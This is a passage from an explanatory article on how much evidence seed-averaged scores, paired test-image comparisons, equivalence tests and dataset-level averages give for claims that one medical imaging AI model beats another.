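3. The interval is 2.1 ± 2.97 × 1.15, or about −1.3 to 5.5.

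The hand-written prompts might therefore add more than five points on skin lesions, or they might make the detector slightly worse. If Qin and colleagues divided by n to compute their standard deviations, the interval widens to −2.1 to 6.3. The hand-written prompts also had the higher mean on foot ulcers, polyps and blood cells, the other three kinds of image in the same table. That consistency is better evidence that they help than the skin lesion result alone.

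Qin and colleagues describe their standard deviations as relatively small and conclude that the method isn't sensitive to randomness. Three seeds are too few to support that conclusion, since a measured standard deviation of 1.08 points is compatible with a true value from 0.6 to 6.8 points. There is also too little data to conclude that the hand-written prompts give less variable results than the class names. With three runs each, one standard deviation must be more than 6.2 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and here the ratio is 1.5.

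The interval formula can fail for scores near zero, where a normal distribution is a bad approximation. With one-shot training, the same detector had an average precision of 2.5 ± 2.06 at finding lung nodules on CT. The formula gives an interval from −2.6 to 7.6, although average precision can't be negative.

In the second comparison, from *Beyond Attention Maps*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to answer multiple-choice questions about liver CT scans taken without contrast agent. Their method, VIVID, also uses matching scans with contrast agent to guide training. On data from a different source than the training scans, VIVID scored 52.17 ± 0.47 over three seeds. The best of the three competing training methods, Med-OPD, scored 47.13 ± 0.59.

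| | Skin lesions | Liver CT, external data |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means | 2.1 | 5.04 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| Degrees of freedom | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 95% multiplier | 2.97 | 2.83 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −1.3 to 5.5 | 3.8 to 6.3 |

Three runs are enough here because the difference is almost ten times the typical standard deviation. The other definition of standard deviation would widen the interval only to 3.5–6.6. On internal data, which came from the same source as the training scans, the difference was 1.98 points, with an interval of about 1.2–2.7.

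The interval reflects only what varied between the runs. Zhao and colleagues started every method from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the seeds apparently affected only one further epoch of training (one pass through the training data). Changing the seed of the earlier fine-tuning might change the scores more than changing the seed of that last epoch. The interval also doesn't reflect the choice of the 44 patients in the external test set.

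The size of VIVID's lead also depends on the baseline. The shared checkpoint scored 48.89% on the external data before any of the four methods trained it further, higher than the three-seed average of every competing method. VIVID leads that checkpoint by about 3.3 points, not 5. This lead has no interval because the checkpoint has only one score.

Zhao and colleagues report only one score per method for a larger, four-billion-parameter model. Averaged over liver, brain and breast scans, VIVID beat the best competing method by only 0.32 points on internal data. If the larger model varies as much between seeds as the smaller one does on liver scans, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so a lead of 0.32 could easily disappear with another seed.

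Welch's interval treats the two groups of runs as independent. If each seed gave both models the same support set, it would be better to subtract one model's score from the other's for each seed and analyse the three differences, because the effect of an unusually easy or hard support set would largely cancel out. This requires the score of every run, which a table of means and standard deviations doesn't contain.

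### How many runs a comparison needs

Let Δ be the smallest difference worth detecting and σ the standard deviation across runs, assumed equal for both models. The number of runs per model is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ²

Here z₁ = 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Power is the probability of finding a significant difference when the true difference is Δ. Since 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per model. Detecting a gap half that size takes about four times as many, or 63 runs per model.

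For large gaps, the formula underestimates the number of runs needed because it treats σ as known. It gives four runs for a gap of two standard deviations, while a calculation based on the t distribution gives six. With three runs per model, the true gap has to be about three standard deviations for 80% power.

In the skin lesion comparison, the two standard deviations combine to 1.41 points. According to the formula, detecting a true difference of 2.1 points requires eight runs per prompt type. This estimate is very uncertain because the combined standard deviation has only four degrees of freedom. The true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times as large, so the required number of runs could be anywhere from 3 to about 60.

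Researchers often run a small pilot first and use its standard deviation to plan the main experiment. Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their seeds. They aimed for 80% power, using a related formula for showing that two methods are equivalent. With pilots of five runs per method, the main experiments succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time. About two thirds of the pilots had led to experiments that were too small, partly because a standard deviation from a few runs is more often too low than too high, and partly because a small pilot usually misses the rare seeds that train badly.

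Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the pilot's variance raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. This is practical for prompt learning on a few dozen images, where each run takes little compute. For fine-tuning a large generative model, even ten runs may take too much compute, and then it makes more sense to report a wide interval than none.

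### Variation from runs and from test items

The spread between runs is only one source of uncertainty in a score. Knopov and Shvai separate it from the uncertainty due to the test items, such as images or questions, with a two-level model:

score of a run = μ + a + e

Here μ is the method's average score over all possible seeds and test items. The term a is the effect of the seed, with variance σ², and e is the effect of the particular items in the test set, with average variance v. If every run had its own fresh test set, the variance of the difference between two methods A and B would be

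(σ_A² + v_A)/n_A + (σ_B² + v_B)/n_B

More test items reduce v but not σ², so once v is small, only more runs make the comparison more precise.

Runs nearly always share one test set. If that set happens to be unusually easy or hard, all their scores shift in the same direction, and the standard deviation across runs mostly misses this shift. Knopov and Shvai give an example in which 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT classified 872 sentences as positive or negative. Accuracy averaged 92.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points across the copies. If each copy had been tested on its own random sample of 872 sentences, sampling alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.92 points. The scores varied much less than that because the copies tended to get the same sentences right, and 82% of the sentences were classified correctly by all 25.

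A small standard deviation across runs on the same test set is consistent with large uncertainty about performance on other test items. Comparing two methods cancels some of this uncertainty, since an easy test set raises both scores. But one method may happen to do better than the other on these particular items. That part of the difference doesn't shrink with more runs, and the standard deviation across runs doesn't measure it. An interval based on runs therefore only helps show which method is better on this test set, averaged over seeds.

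The reverse mistake is to resample the test images while keeping the trained models fixed. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with a large spread between runs, intervals from this method contained the true difference only 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Resampling only the images can't show which of two training methods is better, but it is valid for comparing two particular trained models, such as the frozen commercial models that Khoramfar and colleagues tested on brain scans.

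### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Tonoy and colleagues compared their prompts with ordinary learned prompts of about the same size. With 4 or 16 labelled images per class, average accuracies differed by at most 0.22 points, and in the main text they call the methods "statistically indistinguishable". But they report no significance or equivalence tests in their appendix, where they also say that standard deviations don't establish equivalence.

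A significance test assumes that two methods are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With few runs, the test can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that the methods are equal. In the skin lesion comparison, the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.15), but the interval includes an advantage of five points.

An equivalence test instead assumes that the methods differ by at least a margin δ and tries to reject that assumption. The researcher first chooses δ as the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −δ or lower and one against +δ or higher. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. Krishnamachari suggests the same check with a 95% interval, which is stricter.

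For the skin lesions, the 90% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.7 points. It would support equivalence only with a margin of at least 4.7 points, more than twice the apparent improvement from the hand-written prompts. So the data show neither that the prompts differ nor that they are equally good within any useful margin.

Knopov and Shvai's main example comes from an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two ways of training a network to recognize unfamiliar images. The two runs of the first method had average AUROCs of 0.6998 and 0.7047, and the two runs of the second had 0.7003 and 0.7155. The means differ by less than 0.006, which is within the 0.01 margin for equivalence. But the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to 0.01, so the results don't establish that the methods are equivalent.

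The study had almost no chance of success. For 80% power, if the two methods are in fact identical, the number of runs per method is approximately

n = 2(1.64 + 1.28)² τ² / δ²

where τ is the standard deviation across runs on the shared test set. With the observed value of 0.0080 and a margin of 0.01, this gives 11 runs, and a correction for the small sample raises it to 12. The study had two. In a simulation with the same spread between runs, two runs per method demonstrated equivalence about 3% of the time, even though the simulated methods were identical.

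The estimate of 12 runs per method assumes the most favorable case, in which the methods perform identically. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, each method would need about 42 runs, because the interval would be centered closer to the margin. Halving the margin to 0.005 would raise the requirement from 12 to 45, still assuming identical methods. All of these numbers depend on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. Given that uncertainty, the requirement of 12 could be anything from 4 to about 430, so Knopov and Shvai treat it as an order of magnitude.

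Knopov and Shvai used ten pairs of small image classifiers, matched by seed, to show that two training algorithms gave the same accuracy to within one percentage point. When they repeated the test on every possible set of three pairs, only 3% of the sets led to that conclusion.

Three runs can show more when the spread between runs is small. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the scores of 25 copies of BERT had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model. The difference was 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. That interval excludes zero but lies well within a margin of one point, so the two settings were significantly different but equivalent for practical purposes. Sets of three pairs of runs showed equivalence 67% of the time.

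Rare failures can make the test misleading. If one run in twenty collapses, five runs per method will often include no collapse. Two methods can then pass as equivalent even though one fails more often and has a clearly lower true average. Knopov and Shvai advise looking at the individual scores before testing the mean, and treating the failure rate as a separate result. Estimating that rate takes many runs. Even if one run in five failed, three runs would include no failure about half the time.

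## When a reported advantage of one model over another can be believed

If a paper claims that model A is more robust than model B because A has a higher mean over three seeds on a handful of medical datasets, running more seeds would show whether A's lead holds after retraining. It wouldn't rule out other problems with the claim. The test images may happen to suit A, the datasets may not be representative of medical imaging, or the researchers may have worked harder to get a good score from A than from B.

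### A different sample of test images

Take a test set of 500 images, each from a different patient. Model A classifies 405 correctly (81%) and model B 400 (80%). These totals leave out how often the models disagree:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 370 | 35 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 65 |

On 435 images the models are both right or both wrong, so those images favor neither. A's lead comes entirely from the other 65, which split 35 to 30. If only A is right on b of the n images and only B is right on c of them, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

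√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(65 − 0.05)/500, or 1.6 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead is 1.0 ± 3.2, or about −2.2 to 4.2 points. B could easily come out ahead on another 500 images from the same source.

This is a paired comparison because it uses both models' answers to the same images. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate sets of 500 images would give a wider interval, from −3.9 to 5.9. Pairing helps most when the models make nearly the same mistakes. If they had disagreed on only 15 images, with the leading model right on 10 and the other right on 5, the lead would still be one point, but the interval would run from −0.5 to 2.5. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from an ordinary results table, because it doesn't include b and c.

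If one model is right and the other wrong on 13% of images, as in the example, it takes about 5,000 images for the confidence interval around an observed lead of one percentage point to exclude zero. It takes about 10,000 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

Running more seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of images. Suppose models A and B are each run with many seeds, and for each image we subtract the share of B's runs that get it right from the share of A's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is ±2.2 points with 500 images, and more seeds would not narrow it.

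### Several images from one patient

The calculation above assumes independent images. Two slices of the same tumor are not independent, since a model that misreads one will often misread the other. If each patient contributes m images, and the differences between the models have a correlation of ρ within a patient, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 500 images come from 100 patients, with five images each and a within-patient correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the interval in the example widens to about −4.5 to 6.5. With a correlation of 1, the 500 images would provide no more information than 100 images from different patients.

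The usual solution is to bootstrap patients instead of images, keeping all the images of each patient drawn and scoring both models on the same draw. This also works for scores such as macro-F1, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

A test set that looks huge can contain very few independent cases. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt a published method that finds blur, folds, air bubbles and pen marks on tissue slides. The score is calculated from pixels, but the test set has only 24 slides, and four of them hold 70% of the annotated pixels counted in the score. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the amount of annotation on slide i, was 6.2. It would be 24 if every slide had the same amount.

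The best version of the method had an F1 of 0.688, with an interval from 0.468 to 0.843. Pairing made some comparisons far more precise, such as the one between two closely related versions, where the interval for the difference was about ±0.015. But the interval for the difference from GrandQC, another kind of model, ran from −0.068 to 0.213, because the two models did well on different slides.

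### How many published claims pass this test

Two studies have checked papers from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, the main society for medical image computing. The conference papers cover medical imaging in general, not just vision-language models.

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining a structure such as an organ or tumor. About 83% claimed to beat the state of the art, but 55% reported no measure of variability, and only one paper gave confidence intervals. Of the papers that reported a standard deviation, 62% didn't explain how they had computed it.

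Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the missing confidence intervals for 77 segmentation papers from the reported average Dice scores, which measure overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1. They could do this because, in results from an earlier competition, a method's average Dice score predicted fairly well how much its scores varied between scans. The median interval for the top method was 0.03 wide, while its median lead over the runner-up was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's average lay inside the top method's interval.

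An interval for one method doesn't account for both methods being tested on the same scans, so that last figure doesn't show that 65% of the leads were due to chance. In the later study described below, two methods' Dice scores on the same scans had a median correlation of 0.67. At that correlation, if both methods' scores vary equally, an interval for the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.67) = 0.81 times as wide as an interval for one method. This narrows ±0.015 to ±0.012, which is still more than the median lead.

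Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, took up the question of whether the top method was really better. They reviewed 347 papers, the same 221 on segmentation and 126 on classification. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. For those with enough information, they estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was in fact at least as good as the first. For classification, the calculation has three steps:

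1. Take the two accuracies and the size of the test set from the paper, and assume a value for the share of images that both models get right. This gives b and c.
2. Treat all possible true rates of disagreement as equally likely beforehand, and update them with b and c.
3. Compute the probability that B's true accuracy is equal to or higher than A's.

For the example with 35 and 30 images, the result is about 27%. It would be near 50% if the two models had tied.

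The probability that the claim was false was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% for 58% and 25% of them. Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers, out of 347 papers in total, gave the numbers needed to calculate it. The results don't mean that 86% of the classification claims are false, since even a claim with a 30% chance of being false is more likely to be true than not.

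The main weakness is the assumed agreement between models. Christodoulou and colleagues trained five types of network on 12 medical tasks and found that two networks were both right on a median of 67% of images. They then assumed 67% for every classification paper where it was mathematically possible. In the example above, the true figure is 74%, and using 67% instead would raise the calculated probability of a false claim from 27% to 33%.

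The assumption is less realistic for accurate models. Two models with accuracies of 95% and 94% must both be right on at least 89% of the images, so the procedure replaces 67% with 89%. This implies that the models never get the same image wrong. With 500 test images, the probability of a false claim would then be 25%. It would be about 11% if the models shared 20 mistakes, which seems more plausible because some images are hard for every model. The same problem arises whenever the two accuracies average more than 83.5%, so the 86% figure may be too high.

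Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with lower (47%) and higher (83%) agreement, and report that their conclusion held. The method accounts only for the choice of test images, so unlucky seeds and unequal tuning would make some claims less certain than it indicates.

### When an interval can be trusted

A confidence interval can be wrong. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) checked how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true score. They took 19 models on each of 24 medical tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results, and treated that distribution's score as the truth. They drew up to 10,000 artificial test sets of each size and computed an interval for each one.

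Confidence intervals for accuracy were close to their stated reliability with about 50 test images. Balanced accuracy needed about three times as many, because it depends on how well the model does on the rarest class, which may have only a few test images. On sets of 50 images, the intervals for accuracy failed badly only when the classes were unequal in size. This matters for benchmarks such as MedMNIST's skin set, where two thirds of the images show ordinary moles.

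A reliable interval can still be too wide to be useful. An interval 10 points wide typically took about 250 images for classification and about 50 for segmentation. Narrowing the classification interval to 5 points took about 1,000 images for balanced accuracy.

The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores, was the most dependable type of bootstrap overall, and the "basic" bootstrap was usually the worst. A corrected version called BCa, the default in the Python library SciPy, worked well for averages but failed for medians, where it became less reliable as the test set grew. For accuracy on fewer than about 25 images, a formula called the Wilson interval did better than any bootstrap.

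André and colleagues also write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requires companies to report confidence intervals for AI devices. They cite FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft that the agency's website still listed as "not for implementation" in July 2026. In that draft, FDA only recommends that "all performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals".

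Some kinds of medical software are subject to binding US rules. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR), a US federal regulation, requires enough test cases from each important subgroup to characterize performance and its confidence interval. An FDA (2020) order on triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, requires results to be reported with their statistical uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. These rules cover the performance of a single product, so a company could follow them without comparing its model with another.

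### Datasets as the unit of evidence

A confidence interval computed over test images applies only to other images from the same source. A claim about medical imaging in general also depends on which datasets the researchers chose, and each dataset counts as a single observation when testing that claim.

Suppose A's lead over B on five datasets is 8, 1, 0.5, −1 and −1 points. The average lead is 1.5 points, but without the first dataset A would be slightly behind on average. A t interval over the five datasets runs from −3.1 to 6.1. Even if A had won on all five, a test that counts only wins and losses would give a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁵, or 0.06. With six wins out of six it would be 0.03.

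Adding one dataset can reverse a published ranking. In the zero-shot comparison by Peng and colleagues, the medical model MedP-CLIP averaged 54.35% over four diagnostic datasets, seven points ahead of BiomedCLIP at 47.17%. In the same paper, BiomedCLIP was 33 points ahead on Br35H, a set of brain scans with and without tumors. With Br35H as a fifth dataset, the averages would be 55.2% for MedP-CLIP and 56.1% for BiomedCLIP.

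Averages over different tasks also depend on how much weight each task gets. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models, mainly on footage from fixed cameras, such as those in warehouses and on roads. It sorted eight tasks into four groups and averaged the group scores. Object tracking is the only task in its group, so it counts for a quarter of the overall score. On that score, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beats Qwen3.5-27B by 53.3 to 49.3. If all eight tasks counted equally, Qwen would win by 56.1 to 53.9. Neither weighting is wrong, so a claim that one of these models is better overall depends on the weighting used.

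On medical benchmarks, a one-point gain on a two-class task, where guessing gets 50%, isn't equivalent to one on an eight-class task. Pooling all the images doesn't solve this, because the largest dataset in the BiomedCoOp benchmark would then count 140 times as much as the smallest.

Counting each combination of model, dataset and setting as a separate result can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 11 datasets and five support-set sizes, a paper can report 55 comparisons of A with B. But if one dataset's labels happen to suit A, A will probably win there at all five sizes. Gambetti and colleagues' 26 medical results likewise came from only two datasets. It is safer to average the comparisons within each dataset first, which leaves 11 observations instead of 55. Datasets that draw on the same public source should arguably count as one.

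Researchers use whatever datasets hospitals have released, so even 11 datasets aren't a random sample of medical imaging, and an interval over them is only a rough guide. In draft guidance on a similar problem with hospitals, the FDA says that relying on a single site is generally not appropriate, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for testing a device. A paper can avoid the problem by claiming only that A beat B on the datasets tested.

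### Equal treatment of both models

When model A is reported to beat model B, A's developers have usually run the comparison themselves, and they know A better than B. If they try 25 settings for A but only five for B, and report each model's best test score, A will tend to score higher even if the models are equally good and the settings make no difference. For example, if scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 25 will average about two points above the mean and the best of five about 1.2 points, giving A an average lead of about 0.8 points. Repeating the chosen settings with new seeds on the same test images may not remove this lead, because the settings may have been chosen to suit those images.

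A fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts, class descriptions of similar quality and, in few-shot adaptation, the same support sets. Settings should be chosen on separate validation images, and the labels on those images should be counted too, because a method that adapts on 16 images per class but uses thousands of other labelled images to choose its settings has far more labelled data than those 16 per class.

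The slide study shows how much such choices can matter. The method's original developers had reported an F1 of 0.784, ahead of 0.762 for GrandQC. Moutselos and Maglogiannis rebuilt the method and got the opposite order, with 0.688 for their version and 0.755 for GrandQC. Their version had an advantage in that they picked its thresholds from 25 combinations using the test slides and made no such adjustment for GrandQC. Other differences may have hurt it, such as a training set with 2,185 clean image patches, compared with the 63,000 the original developers reported.

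GrandQC's lead over the rebuilt method depended on one scoring decision. GrandQC also marks dark spots and foreign objects, which the benchmark doesn't label as a separate type. When Moutselos and Maglogiannis left those marks out, GrandQC's F1 fell to 0.691, level with the rebuilt method.

The rule for separating tissue from empty background, which any such method needs but papers rarely describe, also had a large effect. In the reconstruction, this rule removed 41% of the blurred area from scoring but only 3% of the air bubbles, because heavily blurred tissue looks like background. The method found 89% of the blurred area that remained, but only 53% of all the blurred area. Two methods can still be compared fairly under the same rule, but these scores don't justify concluding that a method handles blur better than bubbles.

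A score can have a narrow interval and still not measure the ability being tested. On the object-finding task in *VANTAGE-Bench*, the 32-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 scored 4.35 ± 0.91, while the 8-billion version scored 83.88. Bhat and colleagues attribute the low score to the format of the larger model's output rather than its visual ability.

### Which spread to report

Researchers disagree about which source of variation matters most. Bhat and colleagues argue that comparisons between models should use intervals over test items rather than the spread over seeds. Their results support this for the models they tested. When they ran Qwen3-VL-8B with three seeds on a task of checking whether an event happened in a video, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.31 points. The interval over the 163 test items was ±7.6 points, which corresponds to a standard error about 13 times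 the standard deviation across seeds.

The evaluation involved no training, and the models always chose the most likely next word, so changing the seed could have almost no effect. The published intervals each describe a single model. Since all the models answered the same items, intervals for the paired differences between models might separate some whose individual intervals overlap.

Few-shot researchers have good reason to emphasize repeated draws of the support set. On the COVID-19 dataset in Kang and colleagues' study, CoOp's accuracy varied by 40 points across 20 support sets. The test set was so large that a confidence interval over test images alone would be very narrow and miss nearly all of this variation.

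Both sources matter in the slide study. On slides without artifacts, one version of the method wrongly flagged 4.15% of the pixels and a second version flagged 6.14%. A bootstrap over slides gave an interval of 0.84 to 4.60 percentage points for the difference, so the first version seemed clearly better. But when Moutselos and Maglogiannis retrained the first version with a new seed, its rate fell to 2.82%. The bootstrap interval for the difference between these two runs also excluded zero, even though only the seed had changed.

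They therefore suggest not reporting a difference smaller than about twice the standard deviation between seeds, even if it passes a bootstrap. They estimate that standard deviation at 1.2 points, so the difference of 2.0 points is too small to report. However, the estimate comes from only two runs, and the new seed widened the first version's lead over the second. The first version may well be better, but the bootstrap over slides wasn't enough to show it.

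Adding a training term meant to separate clean tissue from artifacts raised F1 from 0.673 to 0.688 with one seed and to 0.692 with the other. Both gains passed the bootstrap and were several times larger than the difference between the seeds, so the improvement is credible. However, the version without the term was trained only once, and if that run scored unusually low, both gains are overestimated.

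Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific:

| Question | What to redraw | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two trained models is better on images like these? | Test images, or patients | Both models |
| Which training method does better on this test set? | Seeds and support sets | Test images |
| Which training method does better on new images from the same source? | Seeds, support sets and test images | The dataset |
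| Which method does better on other kinds of medical images? | Datasets, as well as everything above | Nothing |

A hospital choosing between two finished products needs an answer to the first question. Someone about to adapt a model to a few local images needs an answer to the third, with that hospital's own images as the source. A mean and standard deviation over three seeds addresses only the second question, and only for the choices the seeds controlled, but papers often use it to support claims about the third or fourth.

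### The objection of cost

Resampling test images takes little computing time, so limited resources aren't a convincing reason to skip it. André and colleagues timed bootstraps with about 10,000 resamples, covering all their sample sizes from 10 to 250 images. The whole set took a third of a second for accuracy and about 20 seconds for the slowest metric. Researchers only have to save each model's answer for each image, along with a patient number. Publishing those answers would also let other teams make paired comparisons without running the models again.

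Repeated training takes more compute, especially for large generative models. But even one extra run can be useful, as the slide study showed, because it can reveal that a difference between two models is about as large as the effect of changing the seed.

Test data is often the biggest expense. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a one-point gain in accuracy takes at least about 4,000 images, eight times the median test set of 500. Experts have to label those images, and a rare disease may not have that many patients. A team that can't collect them can still report the paired interval for the images it has. If A got 405 answers right and B got 400, the team could say that A scored one point higher on this test set, and that the data are compatible with B being up to two points better.
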